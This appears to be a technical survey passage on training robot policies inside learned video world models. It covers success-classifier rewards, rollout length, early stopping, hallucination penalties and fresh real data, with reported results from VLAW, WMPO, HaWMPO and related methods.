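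How much a missed success harms training depends on how the policy learns. *VLAW* trains the policy only to imitate accepted attempts, so a missed success is left out. Imagined attempts are easy to produce, so the agent could make up for the stricter threshold by generating one and a half times as many. This doesn't help if the classifier always misses the same kind of success, because the policy is never trained on an example of it. In *WMPO*, a missed success counts as a failure, and if another attempt in its group succeeds, the update makes the missed success less likely. A strict threshold therefore suits imitation better than GRPO.

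### Choosing the rollout length

Shorter rollouts leave less time for errors in the world model to build up, so, as the theory implies, the horizon should be shorter when the model is inaccurate. But a rollout that ends before the rewarded event misses the reward unless a critic estimates it, as in DreamerV3. *WMPO* has no critic, so a short rollout would need a reward for partial progress. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a reward is hard to define and easy to exploit, and they generate complete attempts instead.

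In long videos, distortions accumulate from frame to frame. Zhu and colleagues add noise to the input frames during training, which makes the model less sensitive to flaws in the frames it generates. They report stable videos of hundreds of frames.

A longer video also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each eight-frame clip of a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the classifier would wrongly accept 4% of 50-frame videos and 18% of 200-frame ones. Overlapping clips aren't independent, so the real increase should be smaller. But a threshold that works for short attempts may still be too low for long ones, so the developer should choose it using complete videos as long as those the classifier will judge.

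### Stopping at a predicted success

Ending the rollout at the first predicted success largely stops a policy from staying in one place to collect the same false reward repeatedly.

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a robot on a series of tasks without letting it forget earlier ones. The robot's original policy stays unchanged, and a small network learns to choose the noise from which that policy generates its actions. On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop, this network trains entirely inside a latent world model. A classifier for each task reads the latent state and gives a reward of 1 at every step where it predicts success. The rollout ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90.

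These two rules could reward a policy more for an uncertain success than for a clear one. The classifier has only two classes, so it predicts success at any confidence above 0.5. A policy that kept the confidence at 0.7 could collect a reward at each of the 36 steps in a rollout, while one that clearly completed the task would soon stop receiving rewards. Tharwat and colleagues didn't report this behaviour, and their method raised average success from 63.7% to 79.8% when the network trained on one task at a time. A developer could still avoid the risk by giving a single reward at the step that ends the rollout.

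Early stopping can also hide a failure. In *VLAW*'s stacking task, the blocks must stay upright briefly, so ending a rollout as soon as one block rested on another would reward even a stack that was about to fall. Requiring several confident predictions in a row would prevent this, but it would miss a success just before the end of the rollout.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

The next choice is to reduce rewards from parts of a rollout where the world model is probably wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to give each eight-frame piece of generated video a hallucination score between 0 and 1. To obtain training targets, they replay recorded actions in the world model and compare the generated video with the real one. The comparison covers visual features, depth and motion, and the target also includes a measure of image quality. The score then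 lowers the reward:

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $H$ is the average hallucination score for the piece and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The score agreed well with human judgement on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one accurate clip, the hallucinated one had the higher score 94% of the time. Image quality alone identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so looking sharp is not a good reason to trust a generated video.

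Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. The table gives success rates after 200 training steps with $\alpha = 0.3$.

| Task group | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% | +8.0 |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% | +2.6 |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% | −2.4 |

The gain on Spatial was similar or larger at earlier checkpoints, so it is probably real. The other two changes are small compared with normal fluctuations during training. On Object, for example, the success rate without the score fell from 54.2% to 49.6% between steps 120 and 200. With $\alpha = 1$, success on Goal rose to 66.2%, but Chen and colleagues found this setting by comparing results on the same tasks. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and the earlier method it builds on succeeded in 29, a difference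 too small to show which is better.

The penalty may be weaker than it looks. At $\alpha = 0.3$, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward. *HaWMPO* also uses GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If only one attempt in a group earns a reward, this division exactly cancels the reduction, so a false success has as much influence as it would without the penalty. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more reliable success, by shifting weight towards it.

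Other penalties act on the rollout or the policy. MOReL, an earlier method for learning from fixed recordings, ends the rollout in a penalised state when the world model is too uncertain. Tharwat and colleagues penalise actions that differ from those of the original policy, which keeps the agent closer to situations the model knows. On a task that involved turning off a light bulb, an agent trained with a weak penalty performed poorly outside the world model. With a penalty ten times as strong, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often.

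All these penalties can also suppress real rewards. A new way of completing a task may be unfamiliar to the world model simply because nobody has recorded it, so a strong penalty steers the agent away from discoveries that optimism would encourage. The penalties also miss some false rewards. If the generated video is accurate but the classifier misjudges it, the hallucination score is low and the false reward stays.

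### Collecting fresh real data

Collecting new experience can reduce both false and missed rewards, while the other choices mostly reduce false rewards but cause more missed ones. It also takes the most work, because someone usually has to reset the robot and label the outcomes.

Failures are the most useful part of the new data. Guo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 recorded interactions in their world model and checked whether the generated video showed the right outcome. When fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations, the model showed success in 11 of the 20 interactions that had failed. After they added the policy's own attempts, including the failures, it did so in only one. Here too, missed rewards rose slightly as false ones fell, with the model showing four of the 30 real successes as failures, up from two.

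Each round of *VLAW* uses 50 real attempts and 500 imagined ones per task. After two rounds, average success over five real-robot tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% from training only on the successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues give the world model new data in both rounds but fine-tune the classifier only in the first. As the policy changes, it may produce failures that the classifier has never seen. Labelling some attempts from each new policy would reveal these failures, and the best attempts to check are imagined successes that the robot can't reproduce. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate classifier by having the video model predict frames and rewards together, and it refines that model jointly with the policy.

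Sometimes the world model is too inaccurate for any of these measures to be worth trying. Tharwat and colleagues concluded this about A2World, a large pretrained model, when they used it on new LIBERO tasks. They trained one simple policy to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate A2World's videos of the same actions. The two policies did about equally well on the kinds of task A2World had trained on. On the new tasks, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, and the one trained on A2World's videos only 19.6%. The test used no reward model, so the gap came from the world model's predictions.

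They therefore did not train a reward model in A2World's latent space, where a policy could have exploited these errors. The robot policy learned each new task in the LIBERO simulator from the benchmark's success signal, which gives no false rewards. They used A2World only to generate situations from earlier tasks, in which they trained the small network to keep its old behaviour. This training requires no reward. Average success on the eight new tasks rose from 10.4% to 74.9%.
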